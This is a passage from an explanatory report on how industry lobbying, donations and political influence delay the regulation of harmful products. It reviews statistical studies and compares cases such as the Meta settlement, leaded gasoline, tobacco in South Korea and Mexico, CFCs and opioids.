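If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This clause addresses a real problem, since teenagers shut out of Instagram could open TikTok instead. It also gives Meta a reason to want its rivals restricted, and Meta has publicly urged them to adopt the same measures. The extra money is due only if YouTube and TikTok also pay the same amount between them. The states therefore gain from stricter rules across the industry, whereas the 1998 tobacco settlement gave them an interest in future cigarette sales.

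These terms are binding, so they count as correction if they sharply reduce harm. It is too early to know whether they will, since teenagers can lie about their age and parents can lift the limits. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*), and Zuckerberg never had to testify. The states got their changes quickly but gave up detailed findings like those Judge Kessler made about the tobacco companies.

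The settlement came just under five years after the 2021 disclosures, far sooner than comparable changes to gasoline or cigarettes. This was probably partly because attorneys general from both parties could act without Congress, and Meta would have had to win over dozens of them. It was probably also because a settlement can include terms that a law could not. Jackson quotes some critics who doubted that the concessions would have survived a constitutional challenge if a legislature or judge had imposed them. When Meta agreed to the concessions, it gave up the constitutional defence that had worked best against state laws.

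### Age limits in other countries

Australia acted sooner and went further, passing a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to keep those children from having accounts. In January 2026 the regulator said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Some of those children may have returned under a false age, and the number does not show whether children's mental health improved.

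A company's political influence can be temporary. Australia's government first promised YouTube an exemption from the law, then withdrew it in July 2025 after the online safety regulator advised against it. Denmark's government announced an agreement in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15, and France's National Assembly voted for the same limit in January 2026. The companies still had their money and lobbyists in all three countries. But parents' support for age limits was strong, and none of the three has a free-speech guarantee that judges apply as strictly as American judges apply theirs.

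### A product that carries political speech

Unlike a rule about lead in gasoline, a rule about a social media feed changes what people read, including what they read about the government. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, much like a newspaper's choices about what to print. This gives social media companies a stronger legal defence than Ethyl or Philip Morris had. The defence is also worth having, because a government that can order changes to a feed to protect teenagers might try to use the same power to hide criticism.

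The companies can also campaign through their own products at almost no cost, which lobbying totals don't include. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia while parliament considered a law that would make it pay publishers. It restored the news within days, after the government agreed to amend the bill. In May 2023, just before Brazil's lower house was due to vote on a bill to regulate platforms, Google put a link on its search page to an article criticising the bill. The vote was postponed, though other companies, religious groups and opposition politicians had also opposed the bill.

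This kind of pressure can fail. In March 2024, TikTok showed American users a message urging them to call Congress about a bill that would force the app's sale or ban it, prompted by fears of Chinese control. Calls flooded congressional offices, and a committee approved the bill unanimously the same day. It became law in April. But politicians also need the platforms to reach voters. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, gained millions of followers on it during the 2024 campaign and later said he had "a warm spot" for the app because of his support among young people. After taking office in January 2025, he repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law.

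## Statistical studies of whether political spending works

Researchers have compared hundreds of bills, thousands of elections and decades of disclosure filings to test whether political spending works, because a single case like the menthol ban can't settle the question. They broadly agree on how much companies spend but disagree about what the spending achieves.

### What the spending totals count

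Ultraprocessed food, gambling, tobacco and alcohol companies together spent about $3.26 billion on federal lobbying in the United States from 1998 to 2020. That is about $142 million a year, and 5.7% of all lobbying spending recorded in US disclosure filings.

Chung and colleagues calculated this total from the reports that lobbyists must file by law, which the nonprofit OpenSecrets collects and sorts by industry. They downloaded 110 OpenSecrets spreadsheets, converted the amounts to 2020 dollars and checked 1,047 companies and trade associations one by one. They assigned each to a single industry, which required some judgement. For example, Altria, which owns Philip Morris, appeared in the records for several years as a food company as well as a tobacco company.

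The total overstates lobbying for harmful products because it includes everything these companies lobbied about, even harmless products such as Coca-Cola's bottled water. But it leaves out campaign donations, payments to think tanks and the time chief executives spend with officials. Only 65 of the 121 largest alcohol, tobacco and food companies reported any lobbying of their own, though many of the rest probably paid trade associations to do it.

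The timing of lobbying also suggests that companies spend more when they are threatened. Tobacco lobbying exceeded $110 million in 1998, the year of the settlement with the states, then fell to about $35 million the next year and never returned to its peak. Food lobbying peaked at $104 million in 2009, when a tax on sugary drinks was under discussion. If companies spent a fixed share of their profits on politics, the totals would have changed more smoothly, so profit seems to matter more as a motive for spending than as a source of funds.

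### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

The best-known attempt to measure what lobbying achieved concerns the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill aimed to cut American emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 80% below by 2050. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but it died in the Senate in 2010.

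Economists Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated how much lobbying had reduced its chances. They worked in five steps:

1. They used disclosure filings to find out which companies lobbied on the bill and how much they spent.
2. They took the bill's chance of passing from a prediction market, where people bet on whether it would become law.
3. They compared those odds with share prices. If the bill's chance rises by ten percentage points and a company's shares fall by 1% relative to the market, investors expect passage to cost the company about 10% of its value.
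4. They compared each company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying, and found that companies with more at stake spent more.
5. They fitted a game-theory model to these results to estimate what would have happened if nobody had lobbied.

The third step removed the need to rely on companies' public statements, which may be insincere. Boeing, Ford, Walmart and Marathon Oil were expected losers. General Electric and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, both among the biggest spenders, were expected winners.

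Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago energy policy institute where Rode worked. Companies expected to gain from the bill outspent those expected to lose, but the expected losers' lobbying was more effective. Overall, lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%.

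The social cost follows from that drop, as 13% of an earlier $467 billion estimate of the worldwide damage from the bill's failure is about $60 billion. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) quotes Meng and Rode's possible reasons for the losing companies' advantage. These companies may have organised better, known more about the bill's consequences or lobbied on related issues as well. The data could not show which reason mattered most.

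The result is encouraging for companies that want delay, because they only have to stop a bill. Meng's earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, estimated that the bill would have reduced companies' stock market value by $150 billion. Cutting the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points was therefore worth roughly $20 billion to their shareholders, almost thirty times what both sides spent.

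But the winners' spending also shows that correction can have rich supporters. A rule that hurts one company may create a market for another, which can then lobby for the rule out of its own profits. Olson's scattered victims are therefore not always the only ones pushing for correction. Meng and Rode also suggested giving some of the losing companies free emission permits to weaken their opposition. That would make correction more likely, but it would also reward companies that fought it.

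The estimate that lobbying cut the bill's chance from 55% to 42% is an inference from how much companies were willing to spend, not a direct observation. It assumes they spent sensibly, so it would be wrong if executives lobbied out of habit or ideology, or misjudged their influence. The study also covers only one bill, which attracted about 14% of all recorded lobbying at the time, so its results may not apply to an obscure safety rule.

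### Small effects that repay the spender

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) studied many proposals at once and found a much smaller effect. It covers 538 energy policies that appeared in 445 bills in Congress in 2007 and 2008. Kang followed individual policies because Congress often moves them from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar power first appeared in an energy bill that failed, then became law as part of the bank bailout.

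Simple comparisons in her data would be badly misleading. When all four main energy lobbies (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) worked on a policy, it became law 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the other policies. Policies with lobbyists on both sides also passed more often than those with only supporters (14% versus 8%). This is probably because lobbyists concentrate on proposals that already have a chance, since opposition surely did not help them pass.

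Kang built a model in which each lobby decides whether to fight over a policy and how much to spend. She estimated that lobbying changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.054 percentage points. Lobbying was still profitable because the policies were so valuable. The coal lobby spent about $292,000 on a typical policy worth about $800 million to it, so changing that policy's chance of becoming law by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $800,000.

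In Kang's main model, spending is also more effective for a policy's opponents than for its supporters. A lobby that spent $3 million, with nobody on the other side, could lower a policy's chance of passing by up to 1.2 percentage points but raise it by only 0.05. This agrees with Meng and Rode, but only tentatively, because the difference between supporters and opponents may disappear when Kang uses another formula to connect spending with passage, and the range of uncertainty around the 1.2 points includes zero.

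Kang's study covers only policies that a member of Congress introduced, so it misses any proposal that lobbyists kept out of Congress altogether. Keeping proposals out could be one of lobbying's largest effects. Kang (2015) warned in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, a summary for the London School of Economics, that the results don't mean policy would stay the same if lobbying were banned. Most of the 538 policies were also not corrections. Many were subsidies or tax credits, and a company may fight harder against a rule that threatens its main product than it does over a subsidy or tax credit.

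### Tobacco donations and votes

Campaign donations are easier to link to individual politicians than lobbying is. In *Where there's smoke there's money*, Luke and Krauss (2004) collected the votes of 527 members of Congress on 49 tobacco-related bills between 1997 and 2000. Seventeen tobacco industry committees had given these members $6.8 million since 1993, or about $13,000 each. Republicans voted with the industry 73% of the time and Democrats 23%.

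Luke and Krauss found that members of Congress who received more tobacco industry money voted with the industry more often, even after controlling for party, home state and the amount of tobacco farming there. Each $10,000 was associated with a 9.8% higher likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote among Democrats and a 3.5% higher likelihood among Republicans.

Legislators' votes may explain the donations they receive, a problem called reverse causation. Suppose 100 legislators would always vote with the tobacco industry and 100 would always vote against it. If the industry gives $10,000 to each of its supporters and nothing to its opponents, donations will predict every vote without having changed any. An industry has good reason to donate this way, because it wants its supporters to be re-elected.

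Controlling for party and state only partly solves the problem, because two Democrats from the same state can disagree about regulation, and the industry will know which of them is friendlier. Luke and Krauss also counted donations through 2000, including some made after the votes that the donations were supposed to explain.

The raw figures are even harder to interpret. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids compared contributions to House members with their votes on two measures about funding the federal lawsuit against the tobacco companies. Members who sided with the industry both times had received an average of $11,075, compared with $1,379 for those who supported the lawsuit both times. We would expect this eightfold difference whether the money influenced members' votes or rewarded members who already supported the industry.

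Wright (2004) examined a longer period in *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000* and instead attributed the industry's success more to legislators' general views on business and regulation than to its donations or to the votes of tobacco-growing districts. If he is right, many legislators who received donations would have voted for the industry without them.

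The same difficulty arises with presidents. Donald Trump had supported the energy industry since the start of his candidacy, as the economist Jörg Spenkuch pointed out to Kellogg Insight (2017). His later help for the industry, which some people saw as repayment for the nearly $1 million it gave to his first presidential campaign, may therefore not have been a result of the money.

### Why there is so little money in politics

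In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies gave so little to politicians if donations bought policy. American campaigns cost about $200 million that year, while government decisions were worth hundreds of billions. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found the same mismatch about 30 years later. Defence companies and their employees gave $13.2 million in the 2000 elections, when defence contracts were worth about $134 billion a year. Only 60% of the 500 largest American companies had a political action committee, and only 4% of the committees' donations to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 legal limit.

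If a small donation reliably brought a large return, more companies would give, and those already giving would give more. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most donors do not give as an investment. About 21 million Americans gave an average of about $115 each in the 2000 elections, probably for much the same reasons that people give to charity.

They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes opposite to what donors wanted. The other quarter showed a significant association in the expected direction. If donations never mattered, chance alone should produce such a result only about 2.5% of the time, so the studies are weaker evidence against influence than they seem. But many of the significant results could have arisen because donors give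 to legislators who already agree with them.

Their own test accounts for that preference. They measured how often each member of the House voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In a conventional comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a change of at most two points on a scale of 0 to 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than thirty points. The effect of donations disappeared when they compared each member only with the same member in other years, which removes lasting differences in how members view business.

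This is good evidence that ordinary donations rarely change how a politician votes. It does not rule out effects on which bills reach a vote, what the bills contain, or who wins the election. The data also predate the first super PACs, which may give a company far more influence than a donation of $10,000 per candidate.

Another possible answer to Tullock's puzzle is that companies spend little because they need little, as Zingales suggested about Google. Ansolabehere and colleagues mention a study in which $192,000 in donations from sugar producers saved a subsidy worth about $1 billion a year. They consider such returns implausible, since every industry would rush to earn them. The argument is persuasive for markets in general, but less so where an industry has few organised opponents and has already won over the politicians it needs.

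### Share prices after close elections

Chance largely decides who wins a very close election, so studying these elections can avoid the problem of reverse causation. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Spenkuch looked for nearly tied races in which a company had given to only one of the two candidates. If politicians reward their donors, the company's shares should rise when its candidate narrowly wins and fall when its candidate narrowly loses.

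A research brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, summarises two tests of whether companies benefit when candidates they backed win. In data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than thirty years, share prices moved almost identically whether the candidate a company had backed won or lost. A second test, which used changes in betting odds during Senate campaigns, gave nearly the same result. The findings rule out an average benefit of more than 0.3% of a company's value.

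For a company worth $100 billion, however, 0.3% is $300 million. The test could not detect a benefit of $30 million, which would still be 3,000 times the size of a $10,000 donation. The study is therefore strong evidence that one friendly politician does not greatly change a company's value, but much weaker evidence that donations are a bad investment. It also measures the value of one extra ally, when a company may already have hundreds.

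*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found a larger effect in close special elections, which fill seats that become vacant between regular elections. Companies that had backed the winner outperformed those that had backed the loser by 1.7% to 6.8% of their value. Special elections are rare, so this estimate is based on fewer races, and the much larger study is probably a better guide to the average effect.

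Share prices may also miss benefits that appear in government records. Using close elections, Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2016) found in *Political Influence and Government Investment* that politically connected companies won more government contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight. Of these benefits, looser oversight is closest to what the maker of a harmful product wants. But an official can often change one contract quietly, whereas a ban or safety rule usually requires many people to agree.

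If donations earned enormous returns, the share prices of companies that gave heavily should fall when regulators restrict giving. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* reports that major campaign finance decisions had no apparent effect on the share prices of the companies they affected.

*Betting on the right horse*, a recent study of House elections from 1974 to 2024, improves the evidence on why companies donate. It uses the deaths of sitting members, which make a district's next race more competitive for reasons unrelated to any company. Corporate donations rose after these deaths. This fits a model in which companies trade money for favours when candidates need money most, but the study does not measure the favours.

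### An experiment on access

Donations might buy access to legislators even if they do not change how legislators vote. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with a randomised experiment, the best protection against reverse causation. The political organisation CREDO asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. It told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors.

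Senior officials were available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. When the office did not know the visitors were donors, it offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 2.4% of the time, according to a report reproduced by Election Law Blog. The visitors were real members of the organisation and did not know about the experiment, so they could not have changed their behaviour to help it succeed.

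The experiment shows that being known as a donor helps people get meetings with officials, but not why. Kalla and Broockman caution, in remarks quoted by ThinkProgress, that officials may hope to raise money from donors, or may simply expect them to be better informed or more likely to vote. The experiment also doesn't show whether the meetings affected what officials did. An office might listen and change nothing, or a ten-minute conversation might persuade a committee chair to leave a bill off the agenda.

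Access is probably more useful for delaying new laws than for passing them, because a company that wants a law must persuade a majority to act but may be able to prevent one by giving a few people a reason to wait. But nobody has yet run an experiment that follows a bill from the meeting to its final date.

### The advantage of defending the status quo

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of lobbying across different subjects, followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for four years. About 60% of the campaigns for policy change failed, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in whether campaigns succeeded.

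*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, explains part of the result. Business groups were much richer than citizen groups, but the two often worked together, so the opposing sides of an issue tended to have similar resources. Having all the money on one side did not guarantee success either. Nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nobody organised against them, and only two members of the House voted no. But the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time, and the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut soon disappeared.

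A bill's opponents have an advantage because the bill must pass several stages and they need to stop it at only one. If a bill has an 80% chance of passing each of five stages, its overall chance is 33%. Supporters who make one stage certain raise that to 41%, while opponents who block one stage reduce it to zero.

Legislators are busy and new rules are difficult to pass, which helps a harmful product that is already on sale. The weak relationship between resources and success may therefore mean that its maker would probably win for several years even with hardly any lobbying. In that case much of the correction lag would have happened anyway, and we should attribute less of it to money.

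The study might also understate money's effect in disputes over harmful products. Its randomly chosen issues include many disputes between industries, such as banks against credit unions. The sides are less equal when the people who stand to lose are scattered. In Kang's data, environmental groups spent $35 million on lobbying over two years, while energy companies and their associations spent $608 million. As Leech and colleagues recognise, earlier fights have settled many issues, so a company may be defending a position it used money to win long before the study began.

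### From votes to years

Almost all these studies measure votes, share prices or the chance that a proposal becomes law, but the loop depends on how long correction is delayed. The same change in probability can produce very different delays. If political spending reduces the yearly chance of correction from 50% to 49%, the average wait grows by about two weeks. If it reduces the chance from 5% to 4%, the average wait grows by five years. Even a tiny effect could therefore matter for a product that already faces little risk of correction.

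The Waxman-Markey estimate can be converted into a delay in the same way. If the bill could return in every two-year Congress with the same odds, a fall in its chance of passing from 55% to 42% would add a little over a year to the average wait. But failed proposals seldom return so soon. Congress enacted only two of the 493 failed policies in Kang's data in the following four years. Both were intended to prevent oil spills and passed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. If a failed climate bill must wait fifteen years for its next real chance, the same 13-point fall adds about two years to the average wait.

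Kang's main model also allows a rough estimate of how much it costs to delay a rule. Suppose a rule has an 8.4% chance of passing in each Congress, the average for the 538 policies she studied, so the expected wait is about 24 years. Suppose also that a single opponent spends the same amount in every Congress until the rule passes.

| Opponent's spending per Congress | Increase in the average wait | Cost per year of delay |
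|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 days | $400,000 |
| $66,000 | 5 weeks | $8 million |
| $3 million | 15 weeks | $126 million |

These prices are only illustrative, since they assume constant odds and depend on Kang's uncertain estimate of how well opposition works. The steep increase across rows is more informative than any single price. *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, from Meng's research group emLab, reports that Meng and Rode also found diminishing returns, for both winners and losers. If each further year of delay costs much more than the last, loop gain falls as a company spends more, and the process levels off.

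The statistical evidence supports the second link well, at least in that companies spend more on politics when they have more to lose. It partly supports the third. Lobbying can lower a bill's chances, especially when it defends existing policy, but estimates of the effect range from a fraction of a percentage point to 13 points, and the evidence that ordinary donations change votes is weak. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, a follow-up by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, examines whether the winners on the same 98 issues are still winning, which is closer to measuring the correction lag than the result of a single vote is.

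None of these studies tests the fourth link by tracing the profits from a year of delay into later political budgets. Money was hardly a constraint for the largest energy companies, as for Google and Meta. The seven big oil and gas companies in Kang's data had $1.4 trillion in revenue in 2007. Together with their trade association, they spent $161 million on lobbying over two years, about one hour of the companies' revenue.

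## Comparisons between countries and between products

If industry money delays correction, the same harmful product should stay in use longer in countries where its makers are stronger or officials are easier to buy. Leaded gasoline is a good test because drivers used it almost everywhere, the additive was the same in every country, and governments largely decided how much was legal. But countries with corrupt officials also tend to be poorer, with older cars and refineries, so many would have acted late even without lobbying.

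### Lead in gasoline and corruption

Corruption seems to go with weaker rules. *Trade liberalization, corruption, and environmental policy formation* (Damania, Fredriksson and List, 2003) found this in data from rich and developing countries between 1982 and 1992, measuring policy by the lead content of gasoline. *Endogenous Pollution Havens* (Cole, Elliott and Fredriksson, 2004) estimated the size of the effect in 33 countries over the same years. It rated corruption from 0 to 6 by how likely senior officials were to demand special payments, and compared each country with itself in other years to remove lasting differences between countries.

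Cole and colleagues theorized that foreign companies can make pollution rules weaker or stricter. Each new foreign plant gives the industry more to lose from a strict rule, so the industry offers officials larger bribes. But each new plant also adds competition, which gives the government less reason to keep prices low through weak rules. They expected the bribes to matter more where officials were more corrupt.

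The results broadly fit the theory. In a country with average foreign investment, one extra point of corruption added 0.016 grams of lead to a gallon of gasoline. Where foreign investment was one standard deviation above average, it added about 0.19 grams. If a country were cutting lead by 0.1 grams a gallon each year, these amounts would set it back by about two months and almost two years, respectively.

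These estimates are fragile. The same equation implies that corruption is associated with less lead in countries where foreign investment is below about 8% of GDP, which is hard to explain. Foreign companies may also choose countries for their weak rules, so Cole and colleagues used economic growth and workforce size to predict how much investment each country would attract. But a fast-growing country may also replace its cars sooner, and new cars with catalytic converters need unleaded fuel. Löfgren and Hammar (1999), in *The Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline in the EU*, examined catalytic converters, fuel prices and income as explanations for the European phase-out, none of which requires lobbying.

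Elections may affect regulation as much as bribes do. *Environmentalism, democracy, and pollution control* (Fredriksson, Neumayer and colleagues, 2005) compared lead limits in 104 countries in 1996. Limits were stricter where the largest party won a smaller share of the vote, perhaps because politicians who could lose office paid more attention to the public. This effect tended to be stronger where more people voted, except in dictatorships, where turnout made no difference. Countries with more environmental groups also tended to have stricter limits, though not in every version of the analysis.

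Fredriksson and colleagues found no sign that countries with bigger oil or car industries had more lead in their gasoline. This is weak evidence against the loop, because neither industry is a good stand-in for the makers of the additive. Carmakers wanted unleaded fuel for their catalytic converters, and Innospec, which bribed Indonesian officials, sold the additive from abroad. Lead levels did rise with another measure of industry strength, vehicles per person multiplied by leaded gasoline's share of the market. But that share is large wherever the rules still allow leaded gasoline, so this result is almost circular.

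The lead studies are reasonable evidence that honest officials and competitive elections bring stricter rules. They contain no data on the lead industry's spending, so they can't show how much that spending delayed the rules.

### South Korea and Mexico

South Korean lawmakers proposed picture warnings on cigarette packs in 2002, but the warnings did not appear until December 2016. Hwang, Cho and Lee (2020), in *Analysis of the legislative process related to the implementation of graphic health*, searched the official minutes and meeting documents and found no donations or other payments from tobacco companies to lawmakers. This is weak evidence that no such payments were made, because official minutes are unlikely to record bribes.

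The minutes do show other kinds of contact. In May 2015 a lawmaker told a committee about receiving data that day from KT&G, the country's largest tobacco company, and said the bill would hurt tobacco farmers. A year later, the committee reviewing the detailed rules included a former KT&G director and someone who had advised a law office working for Philip Morris. It recommended removing the requirement to put the pictures at the top of the pack. The health ministry objected and submitted an eye-tracking experiment in which people looked longer at pictures at the top. Neither the former director nor the former adviser attended the next meeting, and the committee dropped its recommendation. The industry's allies still won some concessions, including a clause against overly disgusting pictures.

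These arguments weakened the rule but took little time. For more than ten years before 2015, one bill after another had died in committee without debate, so minutes of debates can't show why. Tobacco companies may have arranged that, or lawmakers may have had other priorities.

Mexico passed a weak tobacco law in 2008, and attempts to improve it also stalled for years. By 2020, lawmakers had introduced more than 100 proposals to strengthen or replace it, and none had succeeded. For *The Perfect Storm*, Crosbie, Perez and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 officials, researchers and campaigners, who all blamed industry influence, a lack of political will and poor coordination among health groups.

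The 2018 election gave the presidency and Congress to a party more willing to act. In February 2021 Carmen Medel, who had proposed a reform, became chair of the lower house's health committee, and the committee approved her bill unanimously six weeks later. Officials said that the industry had offered new lawmakers gifts, holidays and money, and one official said she had received threats from people with photographs of her son. The reform still became law in February 2022, banning smoking in public places and all tobacco advertising. The bill's supporters had dropped plain packaging and a ban on flavours to save the rest.

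Mexico's Supreme Court had allowed states to pass stricter smoking laws than the national one, and by 2020 fifteen states, with more than 60% of the population, had smoke-free laws. Campaigners could then use these laws to show national lawmakers that the policy worked and that people liked it. American tobacco companies used preemption to stop local laws from spreading in this way.

Mexico's reform came 14 years after its weak law, and South Korea's warnings also came 14 years after the first bill. In both countries, proposals failed for a decade or more before one passed fairly quickly. Mexico's tobacco companies still had money in 2021, but they had lost the politicians who protected them. Another year's profits could not easily restore that protection, which suggests that the loop gain is low once power changes hands.

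Crosbie and colleagues may give campaigners too much credit. Six of the eight researchers worked for groups that had campaigned for the law, and they interviewed nobody from the industry.

### The treaty rule on industry influence

Both countries belong to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which came into force in 2005. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. The official guidelines ask governments to meet tobacco companies only when necessary and openly, to refuse gifts and partnerships, and to keep people who work for the industry off committees that make tobacco policy.

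Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco control treaty leaves the industry's profits alone and tries to reduce how much delay each dollar can buy. In Mexico, some officials and lawmakers cancelled meetings with tobacco companies or turned down invitations to their events after health groups explained the rule. In South Korea, people with industry ties sat on the review committee eleven years after the country ratified the treaty. The rule therefore seems to depend on someone pressing officials to follow it.

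The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index tries to measure how well governments keep the industry out of policymaking. Since 2019, local campaign groups have scored their own countries from public evidence, with a higher score meaning more interference. *How Lack of Transparency Serves Tobacco Lobbyists*, by the industry monitoring group STOP, acknowledges that much lobbying happens in secret and never enters the index. In Kenya, for example, British American Tobacco said it had lobbied the government to lift a ban on nicotine pouches, but there was no public information about the lobbying itself. A secretive country could therefore score lower than an open one with the same amount of lobbying.

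The index is also a poor guide to why some countries acted sooner than others. Many had passed their main tobacco laws before 2019, so a good score may be a result of those laws rather than the reason they passed. A better test would check whether countries with better 2019 scores adopted new measures sooner afterwards, allowing for income and the laws they already had.

### Why DuPont gave up CFCs

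Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are the best-known example of a profitable product whose largest manufacturer, DuPont, came to support a ban. Companies used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont questioned the evidence but promised to stop production if reputable science showed a danger to health.

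The popular explanation for DuPont's change of mind is that it had found substitutes it could sell at a profit. If so, correction should have come faster where substitutes were ready. Spray cans fit this prediction well. Other propellants and pump sprays were already on sale, often for less, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, only four years after the warning.

Other uses of CFCs fit this pattern less well. DuPont had identified possible substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration in the 1970s, but largely stopped work on them around 1980. They would cost more than CFCs, and few customers would pay extra without a rule against CFCs. In 1980, DuPont and other companies also formed an alliance to resist further regulation. Substitutes were slow to arrive partly because regulation looked unlikely.

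Regulation looked much more likely by 1986. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had also sued over lead, had forced the Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether to restrict CFCs. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if market conditions justified the investment. A year later, before the main substitutes for refrigeration were on sale, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

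DuPont still did not want a complete ban, and in early March 1988 its chairman refused three senators' request to stop producing CFCs. Later that month, a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Rich countries ended nearly all production by the end of 1995, 21 years after the first warning.

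The order of events suggests that the threat of regulation changed DuPont's position more than the availability of a substitute did. Substitutes then made it easier to agree to a complete ban. An international limit also suited DuPont better than an American one, because it would bind European competitors too. A limit on production also raises the price of what companies can still sell, much as the oil quota Stigler described did.

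CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, while Innospec earned most of its income from its lead additive. DuPont was less cooperative about other products. It was a partner in leaded gasoline, and it hid studies of its fluorinated chemicals for decades. Its managers changed over that time, but the difference suggests that a company's response depends more on the product than on the company's lasting character.

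Earlier research reviewed by Fredriksson and colleagues found that more democratic countries cut CFC emissions more. Those countries were also generally richer and could more easily afford to replace equipment.

### Cigarettes, sugar and opioids

Rimányi, Quick and their colleagues compared three products whose consumption in the United States had peaked and then fallen. Their dates show how long people waited for strong evidence and how soon afterwards consumption peaked.

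| Product | Early warning | Strong evidence | Peak consumption | Fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1912 | 1954 | 1963 | 82% by 2020 |
| Sugar | 1957 | 2006 | 1999 | 15% by 2016 |
| Prescription opioids | 1997 | 2011 | 2011 | 62% by 2022 |

Cigarette sales peaked nine years after strong evidence of harm appeared. Opioid prescriptions peaked in the same year as the strong evidence about opioids, and sugar consumption peaked seven years before the strong evidence about sugar. The long delays therefore came mostly before the evidence was strong. Industry money may have lengthened them, as it did with lead. The sugar industry, for example, paid for research in the 1960s that blamed heart disease on fat.

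Rimányi and colleagues argue that consumption of cigarettes and sugar began to fall when strong evidence, alarmed professionals and a trusted public-health authority or public campaign outweighed corporate marketing. The authority on cigarettes was the US Surgeon General, whose 1964 report led the news across the country. The campaign on sugar was a 1999 petition supported by 72 health organisations and experts.

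The opioid case shows that it can matter a great deal which authority acts. In 2007 the federal government held Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, accountable for misrepresenting the risk of addiction, but prescriptions kept rising. They began to fall only after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, declared an epidemic in 2011. Rimányi and colleagues think doctors responded because they received this warning through medical channels. Purdue had also replaced OxyContin in 2010 with a version that it said was harder to misuse, so the declaration may not fully explain the decline.

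Sales of a harmful product can fall without the harm being corrected. Many people who were already addicted to prescription opioids switched to heroin and later to fentanyl, and opioid deaths did not fall with prescriptions. Sales can also move abroad. As American doctors prescribed less, Mundipharma, which had the same owners as Purdue, used Purdue's methods in other countries. A company that loses sales in one market may still have the profits to defend its sales in another.

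### What separates quick cases from slow ones

The table below compares six cases. The times start from different events, so only large differences mean much.

| Case | Time taken | Safer substitute | Businesses that gained | Just before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in US spray cans | 4 years from the first warning to the ban | Cheap and already on sale | Makers of other sprays | Official scientific review |
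| Other CFCs in rich countries | 21 years from the first warning to the end of production | Costly and unfinished | Makers of substitutes, including DuPont | Ozone hole, then the NASA-led report |
| Leaded gasoline in the US | 52 years from the worker deaths to enforced limits | Available from the 1920s | Makers of catalytic converters | New clean-air law and agency |
| Picture warnings in South Korea | 14 years from the first bill | Not needed | None obvious | Unclear |
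| Smoking and advertising bans in Mexico | 14 years from the weak 2008 law | Not needed | None obvious | Change of government |
| Prescription opioids in the US | 14 years from the doctors' warning to the peak | Limited | None obvious | Official declaration of an epidemic |

Substitutes help because they reduce the cost of a ban and the number of people who will object to it, but they are not enough by themselves and not always necessary. Americans kept using leaded gasoline for decades even though other anti-knock additives had existed since the 1920s. Cigarette sales fell by 82% although many smokers never found a satisfying replacement.

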